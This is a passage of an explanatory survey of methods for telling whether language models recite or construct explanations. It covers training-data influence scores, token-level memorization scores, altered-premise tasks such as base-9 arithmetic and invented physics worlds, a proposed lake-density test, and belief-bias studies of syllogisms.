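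The results depended on what the model had learned. For the grammatical pattern of "there is" or "there are" with a quantity word, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both things in the fact, and at most 26% did in the model trained on Wikipedia. K-FAC was the most consistent method overall. These models were much smaller than those behind chatbots. The researchers also trained only one model for each setting, so some of the results may reflect random differences between training runs.

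Removing the sentences also had less effect than one might expect. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts that its training text supported, and the model trained without the sentences still got about 400 of these right. The search may have missed sentences that used other names, or the model may have worked out the answers from related text. Because each question listed possible answers, the model may sometimes have chosen correctly just by knowing which answers were most common. The same doubts would apply if a model could still explain the frozen lake after researchers had removed the lake pages.

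### Newer methods

Barez and colleagues survey several attempts to get closer to real retraining. *Datamodels* train many models on random subsets of the training text and fit a formula that predicts a model's output from the documents in its subset. TRAK approximates this with only a few trained models. ASTRA (2025) uses EK-FAC as the starting point for a more accurate calculation with the full matrix. *Distributional attribution* (2025) accounts for the randomness of training by estimating how a document changes the distribution of outputs across training runs.

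Sindlinger and colleagues also mention MAGIC (2025) and SOURCE, which follow a document's effect through training. These methods should match the results of retraining more closely, but they are hard to use with many questions at once.

*Concept Influence* (2026) measures a document's effect on a particular concept inside the model. Ordinary influence scores use the probability of the whole answer, so the highest-ranking documents may match the answer's general subject but not the part that interests the researcher. Measuring the effect on one concept could help with an explanation, since most of the words in an account of a frozen lake would be the same even if the physics were wrong.

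There is a simpler way to concentrate on one step, which Sindlinger and colleagues used for facts and grammar. They compared a document's influence on a correct sentence with its influence on an incorrect one that was otherwise almost the same:

difference in influence = influence on the correct sentence − influence on the incorrect sentence.

For the lake, the correct sentence could be "Water colder than 4°C stays at the surface because it is less dense", and the incorrect one could end "because it is more dense". A page that only mentions cold lakes should influence both sentences about equally, while a page that helped the model learn how density works should influence the correct one more.

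### A page that contains the explanation and a page that taught the method

In the study by Sindlinger and colleagues, influential documents often did not contain the fact. Among the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for each fact in the Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. For a question about the capital of France, a sentence that mentions Paris but not France could rank highly. This was partly because the method gives extra weight to very short texts, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." But related examples can also be useful. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself", even though it does not contain "himself".

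A document can influence an explanation without containing it. When a model explains why lakes freeze from the top, one influential page might explain the same thing. Another might explain why warm air rises and never mention lakes, but teach the model how to reason about density. A third might describe skating on a frozen lake and contribute only vocabulary. It would be some evidence of recitation if the first page were the most influential, and some evidence of construction if the second were, though in that case the model could still have filled in a learned outline.

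Reading the pages is not always enough to tell these roles apart, because a page can have more than one. A textbook chapter on frozen lakes contains the explanation, but the model may also have learned from it that lighter fluids rise above heavier ones. Ruis and colleagues' correlations suggest that the two contributions can be separated by checking whether a document also influences other explanations. If the chapter also makes a correct explanation of why smoke gathers under a ceiling more probable, it probably taught the model something general. If it influences only the lake explanation, it more likely supplied the content.

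A full experiment would use many explanations with the same argument pattern, such as that something rises because it is less dense than its surroundings. It would also need control texts in the same style that mention density without using it to explain anything. Without these controls, shared vocabulary could produce the same correlations as a shared argument pattern.

Ruis and colleagues did not test explanations of this kind. Each of their questions had a single checkable answer, and none asked why something happens. They say future work should check whether their findings hold for other kinds of reasoning. An explanation of the frozen lake would probably give a mixed result, because 4°C is a fact to remember, while the step from lower density to floating is a general principle. Researchers would need to calculate the influence on each step separately, because a single score for the whole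 explanation could hide the one step the model constructed.

### Scoring one token at a time

In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) score individual tokens with a method called STIM. It checks whether the model's choice of a token follows the frequencies of words in its training text, rather than estimating what would happen if a document were missing from that text.

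For each token in a piece of reasoning, STIM takes the 20 tokens that the model found most probable at that point. It ranks them by probability and again by how often they occur with certain other words in the training text. The score is the correlation between the two rankings, so it is close to 1 if they agree and close to 0 if they are unrelated. STIM calculates three scores, each with different words for comparison:

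- *Local*: the words immediately before the token. The program uses the longest such string that occurs together with the token in the training text.
- *Mid-range*: up to five words from the model's own answer so far. They come from a part of the answer that is enough by itself to make the model produce the token.
- *Long-range*: the five words in the user's question that most affected the token.

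Suppose a model has written "Water is densest at about" and is choosing the next token. To compute the local score, STIM would count how often "4", "5", "10" and the other candidates follow those words in the training text. The score is high if the most common continuations are also the ones to which the model assigns the highest probabilities.

In one example, a model had to count how often the fruit name "pitanga" appeared in a list, and it wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The token "5" had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training text, so the model may have continued a familiar phrase instead of counting.

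The researchers tested STIM on a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using ordinary and unusual versions of four tasks: mathematical word problems, calculations, counting, and capitalizing book titles. An unusual version might, for example, use numbers in base 2. On word problems, the model's accuracy fell from 82% on the ordinary versions to 25.6% on the unusual ones.

They then checked whether STIM could find the wrong tokens in a faulty reasoning step, using the highest of the three scores for each token. The table shows the results in percent, averaged over all tasks.

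| | STIM | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| The highest-scoring token is wrong | 31.2 | 14.2 |
| At least one of the three highest-scoring tokens is wrong | 56.6 | 38.4 |

STIM worked best on word problems, where the token it scored highest was one of the wrong tokens 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a token chosen at random. On book titles, it was only slightly better than chance. The local score was the highest of the three for up to 67% of the wrong tokens, depending on the task.

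STIM is clearly better than guessing, but it cannot check an explanation on its own. Another model had already found the faulty step, and GPT-4o had decided which tokens in it were wrong, so some labels may be mistaken. A high score also does not always indicate an error. Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on ordinary versions of the tasks, but lower scores on unusual versions, where familiar continuations were more likely to be wrong.

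For the same reason, STIM reveals little about a correct explanation of a common phenomenon. "4" would get a high score whether the model recited the figure of 4°C or worked it out, because the correct answer is also the usual continuation in the training text. STIM would be more informative about an explanation for a lake as salty as the sea, where water keeps getting denser until it freezes and the familiar "4" would be wrong.

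## Changing the premises of a familiar explanation

The familiar explanation of why an ordinary lake freezes from the top is correct, so a model can give it by either reciting or constructing it. A tester can tell which it did by changing one assumption so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. This is an *altered-premise task*, which researchers often call a counterfactual task, and it requires no access to the training text.

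Addition is a simple example. 35 + 26 is 61 in ordinary base 10 but 62 in base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten. A model that has memorized base-10 sums will tend to answer 61, while a model with a general procedure for addition should do about as well in either base. The tester gives the model many questions in both versions and calculates

drop = accuracy on the familiar version − accuracy on the altered version.

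The changed premise must make the familiar answer wrong. In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models to imagine that the gravitational constant was twice as large, and to say whether an iron ball or a feather of the same weight would land first in a vacuum. The two land together with or without the change, so a model could recite the familiar answer and be right. A better question would have been how long the fall takes, because doubling gravity shortens a fall from 100 meters from about 4.5 seconds to about 3.2.

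The model must also have interpreted the new rule correctly. Wu and colleagues test this with a *comprehension check*, a much easier question whose answer also depends on the new rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. The number after 28 is 30, because base 9 has no digit 9, so a model that answers 29 is still counting in base 10. If a model passes the check but gets the sums wrong, a misread instruction doesn't explain the errors.

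### Eleven tasks from 2023

Wu and colleagues (2024) altered 11 tasks and tested the early 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on them. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent, with a range where they altered a task in several ways. They told GPT-4 to think step by step on every task except writing programs.

| Task | What changed | Familiar version | Altered version | Comprehension check |
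|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | 98.2 | 38.6–74.0 | 90–100 |
| Predict a program's output | Positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Write a program | Same change | 82.5 | 40.5 | Same check |
| Find a sentence's subject and verb | English word order | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 | 95–100 |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
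| Give the coordinates of objects | Compass directions swapped, rotated or shuffled | 98.0 | 9.0–71.0 | 100 |
| Draw an object with code | Object upside down or rotated | 86.0 | 47.0–52.0 | 87–99 |
| Place guitar chords | Some strings retuned | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 | 100 |
| Recall a note from a famous melody | Different key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops trade starting squares | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
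| Complete a set in the card game SET | Reversed rule for the number on the cards | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

Accuracy fell on every task, from 6 percentage points for one of the new word orders to 89 when the compass was rotated 180 degrees. In chess, GPT-4 always gave the correct new starting squares for the knights and bishops, but it was hardly better than guessing at judging whether an opening was legal. Half of the openings were legal, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

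The programming result shows why it matters that the new rule makes the familiar answer wrong. The table covers only the 53 problems whose ordinary solution would fail under it. On the full set of 164 problems, many of which have a solution that works under both rules, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 68.2%.

### Difficulty and familiarity

A drop might mean only that the altered task is harder. Wu and colleagues tried to choose changes that kept the difficulty the same, but they acknowledge that this isn't always possible. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10, and base 11 uses one extra digit symbol. A musician asked for the fifth note of a melody in an unusual key will often recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step.

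The arithmetic results are good evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. GPT-4 got 74.0% of the sums right in base 16, 60.2% in base 8, 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9. Base 16 should be the hardest because it needs six extra digits, written as letters. But programmers often use bases 8 and 16, and almost nobody uses 9 or 11. The other models mostly did better in the common bases too. GPT-4's best result with an altered compass was for swapping north and south, possibly because some graphics software measures height downward.

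Another approach is to keep the question and the steps the same and change only the data. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) asked models questions about a database, then asked the same questions after changing its values. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both versions when it only had to look up one cell. On the altered database, its accuracy was 10.1 points lower when it had to combine tables, and 18.9 points lower on the questions that needed the longest reasoning. The changes added no steps, so it is hard to see why they would make the questions more difficult. The model may have replaced a value in the altered table with one it remembered, or it may have misread the original table but answered correctly from memory. In either case, it relied partly on familiar facts.

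*The Table Says Otherwise* also warns that a small drop in score means little if the model already scored badly, because the score has little room to fall. This applies to guitar chords, where GPT-4 was right less than half the time even with standard tuning.

Wu and colleagues suggest that people would also make more mistakes on altered tasks if they had to answer quickly, but could largely recover with enough time. They didn't test this, but it seems plausible. Most adults know by heart that 7 + 5 is 12 but would have to work out that it is 13 in base 9. They would be slower and would probably make mistakes, but nobody would conclude that they don't understand addition.

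A drop therefore shows that a model relied partly on familiar cases, but it doesn't show that the model only recites. With step-by-step reasoning, the early Claude model got 0.9% of the base-9 sums right, about what a model would get if it kept adding in base 10. GPT-4 got 38.6%, so it must often have done something other than add in base 10.

The size of the drop also doesn't measure how much the model could have worked out. When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the question, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 88.4% in base 9 and to 99.9% in base 8, the latter the same as in base 10. They stress that a gap remained in the other three bases. But 16 examples can't contain the answers to a thousand different sums, so GPT-4 must have been able to use a more general procedure than the one it used without them.

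### How reasoning models do

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This gives them more opportunity to detect that a problem has changed, but in 2025 they still often failed to. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) paired 158 easy text problems and 57 image problems, most at elementary-school level, with versions that slightly changed a crucial condition. The leading models' accuracy often fell by more than 60% on the changed versions.

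When a change is subtle, it is hard to tell whether a model that failed overlooked the new condition or noticed it and treated it as a mistake. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a clear case of the second failure. Its puzzle resembled the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves discs between pegs, but the instructions stated outright that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem. A model treated this sentence as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

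The model was wrong, but its reasoning had some basis. Users make typos, and a puzzle that differs from a famous one in a single detail is often the famous one with a mistake in it. Such a failure is evidence that the model favors familiar problems, but only weak evidence that it could not have solved the new one. Testers can reduce this ambiguity by announcing the change. In the SET task, for instance, Wu and colleagues told the models that this was not the original game and one rule was different.

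A model can also accept a new premise and then go back to the familiar fact halfway through. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. When the premises contradicted known facts, the larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the smaller model's from 64.2% to 36.0%. The researchers read the models' reasoning and concluded that the models were reciting what they already knew instead of applying the new rule. The result may not apply to the leading chatbots, which are far more capable than models of this size.

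Stronger reasoning models do well on some altered tasks. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), models such as o4-mini and QwQ-32B were almost perfect at predicting what a computer program would do after a stated change, but they got fewer than half the questions right when they first had to work out something hidden. For example, a question might give a program's output but only some of its inputs, and ask what the output would have been if one input had been different. Mistakes on such questions are not clearly a sign of recitation, because the model has to infer the missing inputs before it can apply the change, and that would be hard in a familiar setting too.

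The newest results are for open-ended questions. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six leading models to follow the consequences of an imaginary change through a long chain of causes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best. All six were far from perfect, though they did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable laws determine more of what follows. A low score doesn't by itself show that a model fell back on familiar answers. To show that, we would also need its score on equally long questions about the real world.

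None of these studies repeated the 11 tasks from 2023, so they don't measure how much the original drops have shrunk. They suggest that newer models can usually apply an explicit, simple change but tend to revert to familiar facts when the change is subtle or the reasoning is long.

### Three worlds with unfamiliar physics

Most altered-premise tasks give the model the new rule. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, instead described what an observer would see in an unfamiliar world and asked models to find its laws. Finding the laws is harder than applying a given rule, and closer to constructing an explanation.

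The first world replaces Newton's law *F* = *ma*, in which force produces acceleration, with *F* = *mv*, in which force produces speed. According to the 12 observations for this world, a block moves at full speed the instant someone pulls it and stops the instant they let go. Pulling twice as hard makes the block move twice as fast, and a block twice as heavy moves half as fast.

The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics. Heavier things fall faster, a cart stops soon after the push ends, smoke rises and stones sink without being pushed, and the sun and stars follow separate rules. Models' training data probably describes this theory many times, nearly always with the comment that it is wrong.

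In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second, without friction or any other cause. The swing of a weight on a spring, the temperature of a sealed cup of water, the speed of a spinning top and the radius of a marble's orbit all shrink this way. A model can calculate the rate from figures in the observations, such as the spring's swing shrinking from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds.

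Each trial had four stages:

1. *Induction*: find a small set of rules that explains all the observations.
2. *Formulation*: rewrite the rules so that somebody else could apply them, with definitions and limits.
3. *Prediction*: use the rewritten rules to predict what happens in five new situations.
4. *Review*: look back over the first three stages for mistakes.

Every stage took place in a new session, and the model received only its own earlier answers, without the reasoning behind them. In the first stage it also could not use a list of words, such as "acceleration", "mass", "gravity" and "energy", so that it could not borrow textbook physics. Even "there is no acceleration" counted as a violation.

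A Claude model and a GPT model judged every answer against criteria Zhang had fixed in advance. If they disagreed on more than 25% of the answers for a world, a person settled the disputed cases. Each tested model had five trials in each world. To pass a trial, it had to pass the first three stages, including every prediction. In the first two worlds, its rules also had to be well organized, without repetition or unsupported claims.

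| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = *mv* | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The number of passes alone is misleading because models failed for different reasons. In the *F* = *mv* world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials and failed three of them only because its rules were badly organized. If we ignore organization, 9 of the 15 trials would pass.

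Gemini's failures in that world look more like recitation. Zhang reports that in four of its five trials, Gemini brought back *F* = *ma* when it should have found *F* = *mv*. Yet in three of those four trials, all of Gemini's later predictions passed, even though it based them on its own rewritten rules. A model that had fully replaced the new law with Newton's would have predicted, for example, that a steadily pushed block keeps speeding up. Gemini's rules probably combined a familiar idea in one place with the new law in others.

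The results for Aristotle's world are harder to interpret, because a model that knows the history has an advantage. One question is about what a feather would do in a chamber with no air. To meet the criteria, a model must answer that such a chamber cannot exist, which was Aristotle's view. Nothing in the 12 observations rules out an empty chamber, so a model could hardly reach this answer without remembering it from history. In another trial, Claude lost marks partly for writing that it would not "silently import a standard-physics answer" about falling feathers. Claude was trying to set the familiar answer aside, but under the rules, mentioning that answer counted as using it.

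The most interesting failures are in Decay World. The three models made 60 numerical predictions, all with the right direction but 23 with the wrong amount. Getting the direction right is not very impressive, since the observations describe one thing after another shrinking. The wrong amounts are more informative, because Zhang could often trace them to ordinary physics. Typically, the model assumed that some hidden energy was decaying and calculated everything else from it.

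Suppose someone releases a pendulum at an angle of 10°, and the angle shrinks by 1% a second. After 30 seconds it will be about 7.4°. In ordinary physics, a pendulum's energy is proportional to the square of its angle when the swing is small. If the energy shrank by 1% a second instead, the angle would shrink by only about 0.5% a second and would still be about 8.6° after 30 seconds. A model that was told the angle shrinks by 1% a second but answered 8.6° would have noticed the decay but applied it to the energy, which physics textbooks treat as the fundamental quantity.

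Some of these answers may also be reasonable attempts to make sense of Decay World. Zhang says gravity works as usual there, but under ordinary gravity a marble speeds up as its orbit shrinks, so its orbital radius and speed cannot both fall by 1% a second. To resolve this conflict, a model would have had to drop either the rule or the mechanics.

Strict scoring also partly explains the zero passes in Decay World. A model with a 62% chance of getting each number right will get all four right in only about 15% of trials, before the judges consider its rules.

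When a trial contained a mistake in the first three stages, the model usually reported none in its review. It did this in 5 of 6 such trials in the *F* = *mv* world, 7 of 9 in Aristotle's and 10 of 15 in Decay World. So asking a model whether it slipped back into ordinary physics is not a reliable way to find out.

Zhang, the preprint's only author, describes the results as patterns in 45 trials, not as estimates of how often these models would succeed. Three passes out of five are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%, so readers can't use the table to rank the models. The judges were also unreliable, and in every world they disagreed often enough to require a human decision. In the first human-checked round for Aristotle's world, the person agreed with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputed cases, while for *F* = *mv* the person agreed with the Claude judge in 10 of 12.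 In Decay World, the GPT judge reported banned words that were not in the answer and flagged words that were not on the banned list.

The biggest weakness is the lack of a trial with ordinary physics, without which we can't calculate how much the pass rate drops when the physics changes. A model might also often fail to state Newton's laws from everyday observations if it had to avoid the words "mass" and "acceleration" and write a well-organized list. The individual mistakes, such as the hidden energy in Decay World, are therefore better evidence of reliance on familiar physics than the number of passes is.

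### Changing only the numbers or the wording

Other tests keep the rules and change details of the problem. The best known, GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), turns grade-school word problems into templates and fills in new names and numbers. A model that had memorized the answers would fail, but one that had memorized the method would pass. The equivalent for an explanation is to ask about a pond in Norway instead of a lake in Canada, which can reveal that the model copied a text verbatim but not that it followed a learned outline.

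One variant, GSM-NoOp, adds a detail that seems relevant but doesn't change the answer. Zhang reports that accuracy fell by more than 60 percentage points on this variant, and takes this as a sign that models match surface patterns much more than they derive answers. That may be true of the 2024 models. But the familiar method still gives the right answer here, so a model that recited it would have passed. The failures show that the models were easily distracted, which is a weakness in their reasoning but not recitation.

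Zhang also describes ABench-Physics (2025), which turns physics problems into sets of variants and gives credit only if a model solves every variant in a set. This rule lowers scores even when no variant is harder than the original. If a model is right 90% of the time on each of five variants and its mistakes are independent, it will get all five right only about 59% of the time. A tester needs to compare accuracy on individual questions to see whether the changes caused a drop.

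### A lake with different densities

The obvious way to alter the lake explanation is to ask "What if ice sank?", but a correct answer shows very little about whether the model recited or constructed it, because the model can recite this answer as easily as the ordinary explanation. Teachers use this textbook question to show why floating ice matters, and the usual answer is that lakes would freeze from the bottom up and the fish would die.

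A rarer change is to make the ice only slightly heavier than the water around it. Take an imaginary liquid that freezes at 0°C and is densest at 4°C, like water, and suppose its density in grams per cubic centimeter at temperature *T* is

density of the liquid = 1 − 0.001 × ((*T* − 4) / 4)<sup>2</sup>.

This gives 1.0000 at 4°C and 0.9990 at 0°C. Now let the solid have a density of 0.9995, between the two.

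As the weather gets colder, the lake behaves like an ordinary one until the liquid at the surface reaches 0°C. But when that liquid freezes, the solid is denser than the liquid next to it, so it sinks. The liquid gets warmer and denser farther down. The solid stops sinking where the liquid has the same density, which is where

0.001 × ((*T* − 4) / 4)<sup>2</sup> = 0.0005.

Below 4°C, this gives *T* = 4 − 4 × √0.5, or about 1.2°C. The ice melts there because the liquid is above its freezing point. Melting takes heat from the surrounding liquid, so the sinking ice gradually cools the lake from above. Once the whole lake is colder than about 1.2°C, the ice is denser than all of the liquid and sinks to the bed, where it builds up when the liquid is too cold to melt it.

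This makes both familiar answers wrong. A model that recites the ordinary explanation will describe a floating lid of ice. A model that recites the answer to "What if ice sank?" will describe ice building up on the bed from the start and leave out the period when it melts on the way down.

The tester can ask the same question, "Where does the first ice go?", with three different densities for the solid:

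| Density of the solid | Where the first ice goes | Familiar answer that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9985 | It stays at the surface | The ordinary lake |
| 0.9995 | It sinks to the liquid at about 1.2°C and melts | None |
| 1.0005 | It sinks toward the bed | "What if ice sank?" |

To check comprehension, the tester could ask whether the solid is denser than the liquid at 0°C. A model that answers yes and then describes a floating lid has interpreted the densities correctly but still given the familiar explanation. The tester should also state in the question that the densities are deliberate, since a model might otherwise treat 0.9995 as a typo for the density of real ice, about 0.917. Giving the liquid an invented name might also help, though invented words can cause other problems.

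The middle version is still harder than the other two because the model has to compare the solid with the liquid at several depths. To check whether this explains a drop in performance, the tester could put the same numbers into a problem with no familiar answer. For example, the tester could ask where a pellet with a density of 0.9995 comes to rest in a tank of layered liquid whose density increases from 0.9990 at the top to 1.0000 at the bottom. If a model solves the tank problem but says that the ice floats on the lake, the physics was not too hard for it, and the familiar explanation probably caused the error.

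The tester can't be certain that this lake is missing from a model's training text. The densities are made up, so the same combination is unlikely to appear there, but a textbook could contain a similar exercise about another substance. As with any private question, the tester should change the densities after each use.

A correct answer about the altered lake would be good evidence that the model can work out an explanation from densities and temperatures. It would be weaker evidence about how the model explained the ordinary lake, since a model that can derive that explanation may still have recited it. This holds even if the tester asks about the altered lake later in the same conversation, because the model may start working out an explanation only when its familiar answer no longer fits.

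## Replacing familiar things with invented ones

The words in a question can help a model recite an explanation. "Lake" and "freeze" occur together in many explanations, and a model given both words may need little else to retrieve one. In an *invented-term task*, a tester removes this help by replacing the familiar words with made-up ones while keeping the structure of the problem.

Testers also invent things for a different purpose, to see whether a model will offer an explanation when no correct one exists. They make up a disease, a battle or a proverb and ask the model to explain it.

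### Walking whales

A syllogism is a short argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion has to be true whenever the premises are, even if the premises are actually false. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give this example of a valid syllogism with an unbelievable conclusion:

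> All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.

Here is the same argument in invented words:

> All blargs zimon. Glorps are blargs. Therefore glorps zimon.

Glorps are invented, so a model can judge the argument about them only by its structure. If it accepts that argument but rejects the one about whales, its knowledge of whales has affected its answer. This is a *content effect*, a change in reasoning accuracy caused by how believable or familiar the subject is when the logical form stays the same. *Belief bias* is the content effect of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

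Belief bias can also make an invalid argument look valid. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. The mistake is easier to see in "All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; therefore mice are insects", which has the same form.

In 1983 Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard reported that people often judge an invalid syllogism valid if its conclusion is plausible, an effect called belief bias. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues looked for similar effects in language models in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), and found them in syllogisms and the Wason selection task, according to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025). In the Wason task, a person sees four cards and chooses which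 to turn over to check a rule, such as "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." People usually do badly with vowels and numbers but much better when the rule is about who may drink alcohol.

A model can show belief bias without reciting anything. It could reject the argument about whales because whales don't walk, without following the logic, even if its training data contained no similar argument. Similarly, it might accept the explanation "The surface is nearest the cold air, so it freezes first" because lakes do freeze at the surface, without checking whether the reason is good enough.

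### How strong is the effect?

Poddar and colleagues measured belief bias in 14 models released in 2024 and 2025. They took 40 syllogisms and made three more versions of each: one with invented words, one with the premises in the opposite order, and one with both changes. The models had to label all 160 arguments "correct" or "incorrect". The measure was

belief bias = accuracy when logic and belief agree − accuracy when they conflict.

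Twelve of the 14 models had a positive bias, and the average bias across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points. The four most accurate models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B, had biases under 2 points. Weaker models mostly had larger biases, up to 46.9 points for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

These figures are less informative than they look, because the researchers counted every conclusion with invented words as unbelievable. By their totals, 64 of the 82 arguments in which logic and belief "agree" are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in which they "conflict". A program that answered "incorrect" every time without reading the arguments would get 78% of the first group right and 26% of the second, a belief bias of about 52 points.

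Llama 3.2 3B was close to being such a program. It accepted only 16.2% of the valid arguments and about 2% of the invalid ones. A model that accepted valid and invalid arguments at those rates regardless of their content would have a measured bias of about 43 points, so belief explains very little of Llama's 46.9. Gemma 3 27B had the opposite tendency, accepting 93% of the valid arguments and more than half of the invalid ones, and its measured bias was −13.7 points.

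The result for the four best models is more reliable. Each was right at least 97.5% of the time in both groups, so any bias can only be small.

Bertolazzi and colleagues use a better measure. They compare plausible and implausible conclusions separately for valid and invalid arguments, then take the average:

content effect = ½ × [(accuracy on valid plausible − accuracy on valid implausible) + (accuracy on invalid implausible − accuracy on invalid plausible)].

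A program that always answers "invalid" gets a content effect of zero. The researchers built 1,280 syllogisms, half with plausible conclusions, and used 30% for testing. The table shows accuracy in percent for two models, which either answered directly or reasoned step by step first.

| | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
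| Valid, plausible | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| Content effect (from −1 to 1) | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

Both models rejected about four in ten valid arguments with implausible conclusions when they answered directly. Reasoning step by step removed most of the effect. A test of whether a model can separate logic from belief should therefore let it reason step by step. To find out what the model does by default, a tester should run it both with and without that reasoning.

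Content effects also occur outside syllogisms about animals. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) found them in arguments about what people must or may do and in arguments about what is certain or possible. They put nonsense sentences, such as "It is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet", in a separate category, which avoided the problem of counting them as unbelievable.

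### Validity and plausibility inside the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause of the effect inside the models. Each layer of a model turns the text it processes into a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over the arguments that a model classified as valid and subtracted the average for those it classified as invalid, which gave a vector pointing from "invalid" toward "valid". They made a second vector in the same way from single statements that the model classified as true or false.

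The two vectors were similar in the layers where they strongly affected the model's answers, with an average cosine similarity between about 0.5 and 0.64, depending on the model and the type of prompt. For comparison, the researchers made vectors for whether a request is harmless and for whether one word names a broader category than another. Their similarity to the validity vector was between −0.17 and 0.13, so the similarity between the original two vectors isn't just a result of every task having two possible answers.

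The overlap also affected behaviour. The researchers could often reverse a model's verdict on whether an argument was valid by adding or subtracting the "true" vector from the model's numbers as it judged the argument. They could likewise use the validity vector to reverse verdicts on whether a statement was true. Across ten models, greater overlap was associated with a larger content effect.

The overlap can't be the whole explanation, because step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing how similar the vectors were. The experiments also don't show why the overlap exists. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises, so models seldom encounter validity and truth separately.

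### A competition to remove content effects

In 2026 SemEval, a long-running series of competitions in language processing, included a task on separating logic from content. Teams built systems to judge whether syllogisms were valid. In other parts of the task, the systems had to pick out the relevant premises or work in several languages, although the organisers supplied training examples only in English. The main score divided accuracy by a penalty for the content effect (CE):

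score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)).

Several teams did well by not relying on the language model to do the logic. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had a small model translate each sentence into a logical formula and a separate program check whether the conclusion followed. In their own tests, this system was 95.8% accurate with a content effect of 2.3 points, compared with 84.2% and 14.7 points when the same model answered directly. Tran (2026) also found that using a separate program for the logic reduced the bias, and *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reduced it by stripping each argument down to its structure.

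Kartáč and colleagues also gave the formulas back to the language model and asked it for the verdict. The content effect rose to 20.2 points, probably because the formulas still contained recognizable names such as "electronicdevice". A language model can still tell the subject from these names, unlike a program that ignores them.

The winning method, by Fu, He and colleagues (2026), got a perfect score on the basic English task by reducing each argument to its form and looking the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones. This is much like the imaginary program LOOK-UP, except that this table covers every case. A language model could do something similar, since logic textbooks present these forms with letters in place of words. If it judges an argument about glorps correctly, it didn't need to know about glorps, but it may still have recited the rule for that form.

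The official scores are also a poor guide to how the other teams compare. The basic test had only 191 arguments, about 48 for each combination of validity and plausibility, so a few random errors could look like a content effect. Kartáč and colleagues calculate that a system with 98% accuracy and no bias would show a measured effect of about 2.3 points on average, which would cut its score to less than half of a perfect system's. Only four entries had an effect significantly different from chance.

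### Languages that nobody speaks

A textbook pattern helps much less when the rules themselves are new. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave models the rules of invented languages, but no examples, and asked for text that followed the rules. They were testing a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, the view that superficial patterns, such as which symbols tend to follow which, explain everything models do. They therefore chose rules that required text very unlikely in ordinary English.

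The experiments covered GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions), and a Qwen model with its reasoning switched on or off. Each set-up produced 50 outputs per rule. The tasks fell into three groups.

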